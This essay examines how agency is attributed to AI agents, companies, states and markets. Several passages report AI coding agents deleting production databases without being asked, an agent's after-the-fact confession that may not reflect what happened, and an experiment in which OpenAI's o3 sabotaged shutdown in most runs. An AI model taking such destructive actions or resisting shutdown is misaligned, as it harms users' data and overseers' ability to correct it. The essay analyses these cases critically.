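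The character is the candidate most likely to mislead people, because it talks. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints. In what reads like a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read the documentation, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. A log can show whether it opened the documentation. But the model wrote the rest afterwards, in answer to an accusation, and "I guessed" may be what a contrite assistant would say rather than an accurate report of what produced the command. The agent's instructions already included the rule against destructive commands, so adding a sterner one seems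 unlikely to help much.

According to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane himself put more weight on the surrounding systems. Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, let a single command delete a database without confirmation and kept the backups in the same place. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since given customers 48 hours to undo any deletion, including deletions requested by programs. This protects customers from mistakes by any model or employee. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, wrongly described Cursor as operated by Anthropic, so a reader who wanted better safeguards in Cursor would have complained to the wrong company.

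Some users blame themselves when an AI tool causes damage. Alexey Grigorev lost two and a half years of records when Claude Code ran a command that tore down the servers behind his websites. He had given it a file describing both sites after it advised him to keep them separate. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, he says he relied on the agent too much. He now reviews each plan and runs destructive commands himself.

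### Counting AI agents

Guillemot could reconstruct what had happened because the logs were on his own machine. This is harder when agents from several companies work together. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 that lets Claude speed up its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT model, a cluster of small Qwen models and the Alexa system in the house. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody claims the version of Claude recorded in the logs, and the Qwen copies no longer exist.

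Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, distinguish *thin* from *thick* identification. Thin identification connects an AI system's action to a person who can answer for it. Thick identification picks out the agent itself, which is whatever collection of copies, models and memories pursues one coherent set of goals. They think the law needs both, because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do, and penalizing the agent would sometimes work better.

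A penalty deters an agent only if it frustrates that agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either one succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law should treat the pair as a single agent.

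It is often unclear whether AI systems should be counted as one agent or several. Copies of a model may share one set of goals or each have their own, and models from different companies may cooperate so closely that the brand name is little help in identifying the agent. An agent may last only for a single task, or its weights, instructions and memories may be gradually replaced until nothing of the original is left. Someone may copy only an agent's weights or copy the whole conversation as well, leaving two agents that could each be considered the original. Nobody can yet read a system's goals from its weights, so observers have to infer them from behaviour, but two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

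In an experiment by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown of "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that this was their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take the last result as a sign that some models care about their copies, although the models may simply have been responding to the dramatic wording. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, partly to reduce resistance of this kind. That can work only if whatever resists shutdown has goals that the preserved weights would still serve.

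Their legal solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Acting in its name would require a digital certificate, which the AI system in charge could share with other systems, within limits. A public record of owners would provide thin identification.

Arbel and colleagues rely on financial incentives to achieve thick identification. Agents need computing power to do almost anything, and the A-corp would hold the funds that pay for it. Its managers would therefore have reason to share control only with systems whose goals match theirs. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their funds and disappear. Each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent, whichever copies run it.

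This plan is attractive because a registry can be used to check which systems hold a certificate, whereas nobody can check directly which ones share goals. But the argument that the two will coincide concerns the long run, and a badly organised A-corp could do a lot of damage before it went bankrupt. An A-corp also wouldn't have done much to explain the loss of Guillemot's files, even if it made clear whom to sue. The register would have listed him as the owner, and the certificate could have stayed the same while Anthropic's software changed the model twice.

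Arbel and colleagues expect critics to say that they are treating software as people. They reply that their approach is behaviourist and requires only collections of systems that *behave* as if they were pursuing goals, and that change course when incentives change. The systems don't have to be conscious, and their desires don't have to matter morally. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the A-corp depends on machines having feelings. Whether actual systems would respond to fines is a separate, factual question. They have built a simulation in which readers can watch language models react to changing legal penalties, but sensible reactions in a simulation are weaker evidence than sensible reactions when a real budget is at stake.

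### Names that assume the answer

A behaviourist must draw evidence from the behaviour, not from the labels engineers put on it. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott ridiculed colleagues who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to give them. Paine (2009) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post with the same title as McDermott's paper, that these "wishful mnemonics" describe what a programmer would like the program to do. A researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott thought such a researcher was most likely to mislead himself, and advised renaming the loop G0034 and checking whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something.

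Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples. A program stores the information that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND, which looks like a small piece of psychology. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, only a link between a word and a code remains.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) finds the same habit in later work. An IBM executive said its Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and AlphaGo's lead researcher described what the program "thought" about its chances of winning. Researchers named one test the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and high scores on tests like it led to headlines about computers that read better than people. The paper argues that the public doesn't know these words are shorthand, and that using them can influence experts too. It is responding to the usual defence, which is that experts know the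 words are shorthand. This argument doesn't depend on the paper's 2021 picture of what AI can do.

The "safe" delete script in Guillemot's case is a clear example of a wishful mnemonic, because its name described what someone hoped it would do. Other words in the story still fit after McDermott's treatment, which replaces a suggestive name with a neutral label. If the model is called G0034, it still found a way for the program to delete the wrong files, wrote a check to prevent that, and tried the check on a folder that it should have protected. It is hard to describe this sequence without saying that G0034 was testing the check.

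The word "agent" may have become a wishful mnemonic. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* compares two papers from one AI conference. In the first, the "agents" are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the second they are programs that learn hide-and-seek by trial and error. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

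The paper proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. An agent must change its surroundings in a lasting, measurable way, which rules out a basic chatbot. It must pursue its goals through multi-step plans and adapt them to circumstances, which rules out anything that only reacts. It must also keep an up-to-date picture of its surroundings from one interaction to the next, so a model that handles each input separately doesn't qualify. Systems that meet all three can be more or less "agentic" on five scales, including autonomy and learning.

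These requirements help distinguish the things "Claude" could refer to. A file of weights on a disk meets none of them, but the same weights with a task, a memory and the power to run commands can meet all three. The paper's exclusion of systems with fixed targets seems too strict, since a chess program that plans many moves ahead might fail because it only ever aims to win. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions and prefer to grade each system on its autonomy, its power to affect things, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. AlphaGo, which plays one game, and a Waymo driverless car are then both agents, with different profiles. A profile is more informative than a yes or no, though a lawmaker deciding which products need a licence will still have to draw a line.

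### What plain descriptions leave out

Avoiding goal words altogether can also leave out useful information. "A request to Railway deleted a storage volume" accurately describes what happened at PocketOS, but it omits that the agent had run into a mismatch in its login details and deleted the volume to fix it, although nobody had asked it to. An engineer who knows only about the request will block that kind of request, while one who knows what the agent was trying to fix will expect it to try another way to fix it, which is a testable prediction, and will limit what it can access.

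Arbel and colleagues make the general case with the example of an AI system asked to organise a poetry reading. The system chooses a venue, decides whom to invite and deals with clashing schedules, and no person makes those decisions or checks each one. They argue that calling the system a mere tool explains less and less of what it does. They trace its goals to its original training data, two kinds of later training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the circumstances it encounters.

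They use this list to show that the system's goals are not just copies of somebody else's. It also shows that the goals don't belong to the weights alone, since the same weights with other instructions would pursue something else. "Claude was trying to fix the login problem" is therefore best understood as being about the model together with its tools and instructions. The sentence can be true and useful even if the later confession was only a performance.

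### "AI is taking jobs"

A product name narrows down who or what acted more than "AI" does, because "AI" can refer to any AI product, the companies that sell these products or the managers who buy them. In the headline of Mint's *Tech layoffs 2026* (2026), AI "drives mass job cuts", but an employer decides on every layoff and usually gives a reason.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first half of 2026, employers cited AI for 101,743 of 443,604 cuts, or 23%, more than any other reason, according to Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). They cited market and economic conditions for 19% and closures for 18%. In the first eleven months of 2025, they cited AI for 54,694 of 1.17 million cuts, or less than 5%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Here’s why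 it’s so hard to find a job* (2025).

By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the year's leading reason for announced job cuts, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026). They stayed ahead of AI in November, according to newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report on the latest figures. Announced cuts from January to November were 41% lower than a year earlier, partly because 2025 had included huge government layoffs. "Mass job cuts" is therefore a poor description of the American economy as a whole, though it is fair for the technology industry, where announced cuts rose by 83% in the first half of the year.

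All of these figures depend on what employers choose to say, and some have a motive to mention AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) notes that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced a move into AI. A manager whose sales are falling may well prefer to talk about AI. Layoff figures can also be too low, because they miss jobs that companies never fill. Mint reports that listings for entry-level corporate jobs have fallen by 15%, and that many companies don't replace people who leave.

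Even an honest employer may mean several things by "AI". Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that the money for the lost roles is going to AI whether or not AI replaces the jobs themselves. So when an accountant is laid off, "AI took her job" may mean that software now does her work, that her employer needed her salary to pay for computing power, or that her employer is betting software will be able to do the work next year. Advice to learn a skill that AI lacks might help in the first case, but it would do little in the second, where the software may not do any accounting.

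When "AI" is the only actor in a sentence about job cuts, the sentence leaves out the managers who decide how quickly to cut and the people who could say which tasks the software has taken over. Oracle stated in a financial filing that adopting AI in its operations had led to staff cuts and might lead to more, according to Instantnewsbellaire's *Tech Layoffs* (2026). The same article says that Disney is considering thousands of cuts to lower its annual costs by 20%, though Disney has confirmed none. Procter & Gamble announced in November that it would shrink its manufacturing and supply-chain workforce by 20% to 30% by the end of the decade. Spreading cuts over several years, instead of making them all at once, lets a company rely partly on retirements.

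Leaving out the technology is no better. "Executives are cutting staff to save money" was as true in 1996 as it is in 2026, so it doesn't explain why the share of cuts that employers attribute to AI rose from under 5% to 23%, or why Amazon's October cuts in its devices and services division fell mainly on software developers. Part of the rise may be because AI has become a fashionable excuse, but software can also now do work that it couldn't do a few years ago. "Oracle cut staff after adopting AI in its operations" is hardly longer than "AI is taking jobs", and a laid-off worker can learn from it both who made the decision and what had changed.

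## When a company, a state or a market counts as one agent

"Oracle cut staff" is clearer than "AI is taking jobs", but "Oracle" is a named abstraction too. It covers a board, a large workforce and many rules. The sentence may only be shorthand for what a few executives did, or it may be true of the company itself, if a company can have goals and judgments of its own. Some philosophers think it can, and their best argument is based on the arithmetic of voting. The case for markets is much weaker, because a market has no equivalent of a board or a constitution.

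### The company's reasons and its directors' reasons

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for reaching decisions. As Fourie summarises the argument, this structure combines what individuals do and intend into a decision that belongs to the company. Suppose three directors vote to close a factory. One wants a bonus, another dislikes the town, and the third is tired of arguing. The company has a different reason: its rules require a review of any plant that loses money for three years, and the review recommended closure.

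Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always begin with a company's members, and that the company only carries out and shapes what they intend. The factory example doesn't refute him, since the people who wrote the rule about reviews also had intentions. He would find it harder to explain a group that holds a view its members reject. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit showed that groups can easily end up holding such views.

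### Three judges and two questions

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, start from a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed about courts with several judges. A court has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says that he is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and not otherwise. The three judges see the case like this:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
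|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Judges who are each consistent can reach inconsistent majority decisions, a problem Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. For example, a court of three judges may hold, by two votes to one on each question, that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. If the judges vote only on liability, he goes free. If they vote only on whether there was a contract and whether he broke it, the law makes him liable, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't be.

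List and Pettit prove that no procedure for combining members' views can meet three conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of views that includes everything that follows from them. The conditions are that the procedure accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every member equal weight, and treats every question in the same way.

The proof is short for three judges. Equal weight and equal treatment mean that only the number of votes counts, and that the same number is enough on every question. "There was a contract" and "he broke it" each have two votes. "Both are true" has one vote, and "they are not both true" has two. The court has to accept one of these last two statements and reject the other. If it accepts "they are not both true", two votes are enough, so it must also accept the contract and the breach, and it contradicts itself. If it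 accepts "both are true", one vote is enough and two are not, so it must reject the contract and the breach taken separately, which is also a contradiction.

Real groups avoid inconsistency by giving up one of the conditions. Many companies give their directors the authority to resolve contradictions, so members no longer have equal weight. A court can first decide whether there was a contract and a breach, then let those answers determine liability, so it no longer treats all questions alike. A group may also happen to have members who can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so the group's views are as consistent as that person's.

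*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes three workers who own their company and are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions is not met and the other two are, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a majority who think it is met. If the workers vote on the conditions separately and act on the results, the company will adopt a policy that all of its owners reject.

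This is a serious problem for the view that a group's beliefs are just its members' beliefs. Anthony Quinton held that view in the 1970s. For example, he took the statement that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions to mean that all or most industrial workers are. That reading is right for the working class, which has no procedure for forming a view. It is wrong for the workplace, where the company favours the pay sacrifice even though no owner does.

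Few groups vote on a set of linked questions at once, but Pettit argues that most groups with a purpose face the same problem over time. Suppose a party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on whether to increase other spending. Three members, each with consistent views, can produce a majority for that too, which leaves the party with an inconsistent programme. A party that often did this would become a laughing stock, so it comes under pressure to let its earlier decisions limit its later ones. Anyone who wants to predict its September policy then has to look at the party's record as well as its members' opinions.

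The members can still change the result if they can predict it. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach. If she knows that the court will decide the case by its majority votes on those two questions, she can vote against the contract as well, and the defendant will win. Someone who treats the court as a single mind will miss this, as will someone who counts only the judges' sincere opinions. Avoiding these mistakes requires knowing both the judges and the procedure.

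Pettit uses the dilemma to show that a well-organised group can have a consistent set of views, act on it and keep to it, even when those views differ from the views of most people in the group. That is enough for agency in the thin sense, which requires goals and a response to information. The dilemma doesn't show that a group is something extra beyond its members. The members' votes and the procedure together fix everything the court holds, and Pettit agrees that a group can't exist without members.

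### Searle's thirsty lawn

Critics of group agency take their best-known distinction from the philosopher John Searle. A person who wants a drink has what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality, meaning that the wish really exists in a mind. A lawn that hasn't had water for a week may be called thirsty, but it only behaves *as if* it were. Words and signs fall between the two. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* explains that, in Searle's account, their meaning derives from the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain.

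Searle accepted that people can intend things together. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, each thinks "we are carrying it", and he held that this "we" can't be broken down into two separate thoughts of the form "I am carrying it". But he placed the "we" in each person's head, not in a separate group mind.

Velasquez applied the distinction to companies. He thinks they have only as-if intentions, which people ascribe either by analogy or by laying down a rule, as the law does when it treats a company as though it intended something. Kirk Ludwig, in *Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (2007), gives a reason to think that groups lack real intentions. He accepts Searle's principle that a state is mental only if it is conscious or tends to produce conscious states. Ludwig grants that a group could conceivably have a conscious mind, but he doubts that any does.

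Pettit replies that an organised group does everything that makes us credit anyone with beliefs and goals. It pursues its goals according to what it takes to be true, revises its views when the evidence changes, and stays fairly constant over time. Neurons aren't specially mental material, so a group's beliefs don't have to consist of such material either. A company also forms its judgments by its own internal procedures, which answers the objection that somebody else controls it. Pettit admits that such a group is a strange sort of subject, because it perceives and remembers only through its members, holds views on a narrow range of topics, and tends to accept or reject a claim outright, without degrees of confidence.

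Much of this dispute disappears once both sides say which sense of "agent" they mean. If agency requires consciousness, Searle's side is right on present evidence, since nobody has given a good reason to think Oracle feels anything. In the thin sense, the company has a stronger claim to agency than the lawn. Anything we can predict from the lawn's "thirst" we can predict better from facts about grass and water. But we may be able to predict what the company will do next from its adopted policy, even when a poll of its owners would point the other way.

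### When one goal can stand in for many people

A procedure, a record and a set of adopted views are signs of a group agent, but some groups work well together without any of them. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, mention jazz musicians improvising and fish escaping from a predator. They therefore ignore how a group is organised and ask only whether treating it as one agent predicts what it does, including when something changes. Their method has four steps:

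1. Describe the group in detail, with every member making choices in pursuit of that member's own goal.
2. Write a simpler description in which one decision-maker pursues one goal.
3. Say how a change to the members, such as a tax on some of them, translates into a change in the simple description.
4. Make the change in both descriptions and compare the results.

The group counts as one agent with that goal if the two descriptions agree both when nothing changes and after every change under consideration. To exclude goals that fit any behaviour, Jørgensen and colleagues add that a non-trivial agent must act differently in at least two situations.

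Their smallest example has two members, both parts of a learning program. In an *actor–critic* system, the critic predicts how much reward each choice will bring, and the actor picks the choice the critic rates highest. The critic tries only to make its predictions accurate, so neither part aims at the reward itself.

Suppose the program can open a left door worth 2 points or a right door worth 5. After some practice, the critic predicts 2 and 5, and the actor opens the right door. If someone swaps the prizes, the critic corrects its predictions after they turn out wrong, and the actor then moves to the left door. "The system wants points" predicts both choices. It also explains why the pair has an incentive to influence the world beyond the program, since the state of the world determines the reward. Neither the actor nor the critic seems to have that incentive when described separately.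 Kenton and colleagues had suggested in *Discovering Agents* that the pair could be treated as one agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simpler description is valid.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can be a non-trivial agent only if at least one member adapts its policy to what the others do or to changes in the situation.

### Five countries vote on pollution

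Jørgensen and colleagues then tried the method on something closer to politics, a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from pollution at home, up to a point, and loses from the world total. If *q* is the country's pollution and *Q* is the world's, the citizen's satisfaction is

*a* × *q* − *b* × *q*² − *d* × *Q*²,

where *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The researchers lowered *a* for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how all the countries would vote once everyone had reacted to everyone else. They then replaced each country with a single decision-maker whose goal had the same form as a citizen's, and trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens into changes in that goal.

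The countries used one of three voting systems. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens state how much each level of pollution is worth to them, the country picks the level with the highest total, and each citizen pays for any loss their statement causes others. The payment removes the incentive to exaggerate. In median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for everyone.

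The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries. The baseline forecast leaves out the change in the citizens.

| Voting system | Error, baseline | Error, country as one agent | Effect of treating the country as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | error falls by 95% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | error falls by 89% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | error rises by 9% |

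The success of the first system is no accident. A country that maximises its citizens' total satisfaction is maximising

(sum of *a*) × *q* − (sum of *b*) × *q*² − (sum of *d*) × *Q*²,

which has exactly the form of one citizen's goal. The country really does behave like one very large citizen, and the small remaining error presumably comes from the network's imperfect learning.

Median voting also does well. It avoids the contradictions that majority votes produced for the three judges because these citizens vote on one question, whose answers range from less pollution to more. A vote on several linked questions, such as a pollution limit, a tax and a budget, could bring the contradictions back.

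Treating a country as one agent fails when a random dictator rules it, because each draw puts a different person with different wishes in charge. The single-agent model then does slightly worse than a forecast that ignores the taxes and campaigns. The citizens and their wishes could be the same under all three systems, so whether a single goal predicts what a country does depends on how the country turns those wishes into a decision, much as French thought.

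The simulation is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism. They also assumed what form a country's goal would take, so a bad prediction might mean only that the country had a goal of some other form. Whether a group counts as one agent can also depend on what counts as rational behaviour. They show that some groups fail to qualify when each member gives the best response to what the others are doing, but qualify when an agent anticipates how the others will react.

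### Two shoppers who make no sense together

This test doesn't rule out a market. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that buyers and sellers may form something like a team without sharing a goal. Economists have long built models in which a single "representative" consumer stands in for everyone in the economy, which amounts to the simple description in step two. But even if each consumer's choices are consistent, their combined choices can be inconsistent.

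Ann and Ben each have $12 a week for coffee and bread. Ann wants six coffees and spends whatever is left on bread. Ben wants six loaves and spends whatever is left on coffee. Their shopping depends on the prices:

| | Coffee $2, bread $1 | Coffee $1, bread $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 6 coffees, 0 loaves | 6 coffees, 3 loaves |
| Ben buys | 3 coffees, 6 loaves | 0 coffees, 6 loaves |
| **Together** | **9 coffees, 6 loaves** | **6 coffees, 9 loaves** |

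Both have simple, consistent tastes. But no set of tastes could explain the choices of one person who bought the combined baskets with $24 each week. In the first week she spends all her money on nine coffees and six loaves, when six coffees and nine loaves would have cost only $21, so she must like the first basket better. In the second week she spends $24 on six coffees and nine loaves, when the first basket would have cost $21, so she must like the second basket better. The pair even buy more coffee when it is more expensive, because cheap bread leaves Ben with money to spend on it.

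The two-person example reflects a more general result. Between 1972 and 1974 the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out what the consistency of individuals implies about a whole market. They studied *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. If everyone is consistent and well behaved in the usual ways, total excess demand has three properties. It changes without jumps as prices change. It stays the same if all prices double, since everyone's goods are then worth twice as much. Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

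These three properties are almost the only general restrictions on excess demand. Any pattern of excess demand that has them could come from some economy of perfectly consistent people, as long as no price is too close to zero and there are at least as many consumers as goods. A market may have several prices at which supply equals demand, and prices may circle without settling on any of them. An economist who knows that every shopper has a stable goal therefore can't conclude that the market as a whole behaves as if it had one.

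The theorem shows only what can happen, since it allows any tastes and any distribution of wealth. Real people's tastes and incomes may be regular enough to keep total demand well behaved, and people do ordinarily buy less of something when its price goes up. William Gorman also showed in 1953 that a representative consumer is legitimate if everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way, because total demand then acts like one person's however income is divided. Ann and Ben don't come close to meeting that condition. At the prices in the first column, Ann would spend the extra dollar on bread and Ben would spend it on coffee, though only after their first six purchases were secure.

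Alan Kirman complained in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that his fellow economists assumed a representative consumer without any good reason to think that one existed. He argued that even when such a consumer matches everything people buy today, she may react to a new tax differently from the people she replaces. The model would then describe the present but fail as a guide to policy. Jørgensen and colleagues make the same demand in their fourth step, three decades later.

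In Kirman's most striking case, the representative consumer may prefer one situation to another when every actual person prefers the reverse. Pettit's workplace also takes a position that all its members reject, but they agreed to the procedure that produced it, and it commits the company to buying the safety device. Nobody agreed to the representative consumer's preferences, which exist in the economist's model, and nothing happens because of them.

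### Hard to cheat without having one goal

Economists and decision theorists often argue that anything nobody can exploit must act as if it had a single utility function. For example, if a shopper preferred each of two baskets to the other, a trader could swap them back and forth and charge her a few cents each time. The argument seems to apply to competitive markets, which are known to be hard to beat.

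John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that markets are a counterexample to this inference. The earlier example of Ann and Ben suggests why. Their combined shopping is inconsistent, but no trader can profit from this, because each owns a separate basket and refuses any swap that leaves them worse off.

Such refusals need not come from a single utility function. Suppose Ann and Ben run a coffee stall and move it only when both agree. Ann prefers the town square and Ben prefers the station, so the stall stays wherever it already is. Both would like an awning, which is available only in the square. They put it up if the stall is already there, but they don't move from the station to get it, because Ben still prefers the station to the square with an awning.

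One owner with a utility function couldn't behave like this. If she refused to move in either direction, she would have to value the two sites equally. Adding an awning to the square would then make it better than the station, and she would move. Ann and Ben don't move, yet nobody can charge them a fee for each of a series of moves that ends where they started, since they accept only changes that leave neither of them worse off.

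Wentworth treats a market as a large version of the stall. Its traders accept only deals that suit them, and the outcome depends on the market's starting point, particularly how much money each trader had. The absence of easy profits is therefore poor evidence that the market is pursuing a goal.

Wentworth later qualified this. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that members of such a group can often gain by making a deal in advance. Before they know which site will become vacant, Ann and Ben might agree to move whenever one of them would gain a lot and the other would lose a little, since each expects to gain often enough to make the deal worthwhile. Once bound by it, they behave much more like one owner with one set of priorities. That is plausible for two partners in a stall, or for the founders of a company. But the millions of strangers who buy coffee have no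 occasion to make such a deal and no way to enforce it. The qualification therefore helps explain how groups become agents, but gives little reason to treat the coffee market as one.

### Does the market push back?

People who have tried to control prices often feel that they were up against an opponent, as though the market had a price in mind and kept finding new ways to charge it. When a government caps rents, queues form. When it forbids queue-jumping, tenants start secretly paying "key money". When it stops that too, landlords stop making repairs.

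We can test this impression with a small model. Suppose that 100 flats in a town let for $1,500 a month. Each $100 cut in rent attracts six more tenants and leads landlords to withdraw four flats. If the council caps rents at $1,000, landlords will offer 80 flats and 130 tenants will want one.

If tenants can safely pay landlords the difference in secret, the real rent rises back to $1,500 and the landlords let 100 flats again, as someone who thinks the market is defending its price would expect. But suppose that the council stops secret payments and flats go to whoever waits longest. Landlords gain nothing from the waiting, so they still offer 80 flats. The queue grows until only 80 people think a flat is worth the rent and the wait together. With these figures, that happens when the rent plus the value of the tenants' waiting time reaches about $1,833 a month, of which $833 is time. The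 total doesn't return to the "defended" price of $1,500 but ends up higher than tenants paid before the cap.

If the council allots the 80 flats by lottery and prevents subletting, nobody gains by queuing. Some people who would have paid $1,800 lose to people who would have paid $1,100. If the market is an agent trying to serve the highest bidder, it has failed to find another way to do so. The ordinary account, in which landlords and tenants each do the best they can under the rules, gets all three results right. The council can also use it to see which rule leads to which result.

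When people say a market pushes back against a price cap, they are describing a real effect, and anyone planning a cap should expect it. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian (2019) studied San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control to smaller, older apartment buildings. Owners of the affected buildings reduced the rental housing they supplied by 15%, by selling to people who wanted to live there or by redeveloping. This raised rents across the city by an estimated 5%. Each owner had their own reason to sell, and none needed to care about the effect on rents elsewhere.

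By the causal standard, some markets do count as a single agent as far as taxes are concerned. When people spend only a small part of their income on a good, and nobody interferes with its price, competition leads to the quantity that gives buyers and sellers the largest total gain. An economist can then predict the effect of a tax by imagining one planner who maximises that total, just as the researchers could treat a country as one large citizen. The market stops counting as one agent when the council imposes a rent cap and a queue. The planner would still let 100 flats, since each is worth more to its tenant than it costs its landlord, but landlords under the cap let only 80.

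The town's landlords' association challenges the rent cap in court and loses, then pays for a campaign against the councillors who voted for it, and then offers them a compromise. Its members fund all this themselves, though some would rather have sold their properties. These different steps serve one aim, and they would stop if the cap were repealed. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) lists features that the association has and the rental market lacks, including a voice that members accept as speaking for the group and the ability to make and keep commitments. The council can negotiate with the association but not with the market, although it can change what landlords and tenants find worth doing.

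### "France wants"

States are closer to the association than to the rental market. In *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004), the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued that states really do have intentions, on grounds similar to those for other organised groups. Most of his colleagues treated states as persons in their theories but, when asked, called this a convenient fiction. Wendt replied that the theories would hardly work so well if nothing real corresponded to the fiction. He also asked whether states are organisms and whether they are conscious, and was most tentative about consciousness.

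The claim about intentions does not depend on the other two. A state has procedures for adopting a policy, officials with authority to speak for it, and commitments that outlast the people who made them. A new government usually keeps paying the debts and observing the treaties of its predecessor, including some that its own voters and ministers dislike. A lender who wants to know whether France will repay a thirty-year bond learns more from the state's record and finances than from the current finance minister's opinions.

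But a state is also a very large collection of organisations, and they don't always act on a common policy. If the French trade ministry is courting a foreign company while the security services are trying to keep it out, "France wants the investment" describes only the trade ministry's position. An ambassador who relies on that sentence will expect a permit that may not arrive, and would do better to ask which ministry signs it.

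## What social theorists object to, and the replies

Social theorists have warned against treating abstractions as agents since the nineteenth century. On their advice, an ambassador would stop asking what France wants and ask which ministry signs the permit. Some theorists warn that when an abstraction is the subject of a sentence, listeners lose sight of the people whose dealings produced the result. Others object that such sentences leave out a step between cause and effect. Saying that capitalism needs unemployment, for example, doesn't explain why anybody loses a job. Defenders of such sentences have answered both objections, and some of their answers are good.

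### How a price comes to look like a property

Karl Marx, in *Capital* (1867), asked why goods seem to have social powers of their own. Suppose a weaver and a shoemaker never meet, and neither knows how long the other works or for whom. Each finds out at the market what their goods will fetch. If a pair of boots exchanges for ten yards of linen, that ratio is all either of them learns about how their work relates to the other's. After some years at the same ratio, it looks like a fact about boots and linen, much like their weight. When it changes, the weaver says that linen has fallen in value and works longer hours, but the ratio changed because other people changed what they make or buy. Marx called this fetishism, by analogy with religions in which people treat products of their own minds as independent living beings.

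Marx argued that exchange makes relations between people look like relations between things, and he supported this with cases in which people don't meet through exchange. Robinson Crusoe keeps a ledger of the hours each product takes him and finds nothing mysterious in it. A serf knows that the days he spends on his lord's fields are his own labour, given to a particular man. A peasant family divides the ploughing and weaving by age, sex and season without pricing the yarn. So the appearance comes from exchange between strangers and not from hard work or inequality, since a serf may be worse off than a weaver who sells his cloth and still know who is taking his labour.

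Marx thought treating the market as an agent was more than a careless way of speaking. Producers who deal with one another only through the market really are connected through things, and learning this doesn't stop the market from appearing to act by itself, just as discovering the gases in air didn't change the air. A weaver who has read *Capital* still can't sell linen above the going price. This limits what better wording can achieve. If the weaver is told that "buyers are paying less", he knows where to look for the cause, but he still has no one to negotiate with.

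In 1910 a critic named Rykachev dismissed Marx's account of how a price comes to look like a property of the goods as a few superficial analogies. The Soviet economist Isaak Rubin, who quotes him, considered it the basis of Marx's economics. Marx combined the account with a claim, which few economists now accept, that the labour needed to make goods determines what they exchange for. But the account requires only that the price depends on what other people do and that the seller can't see them doing it.

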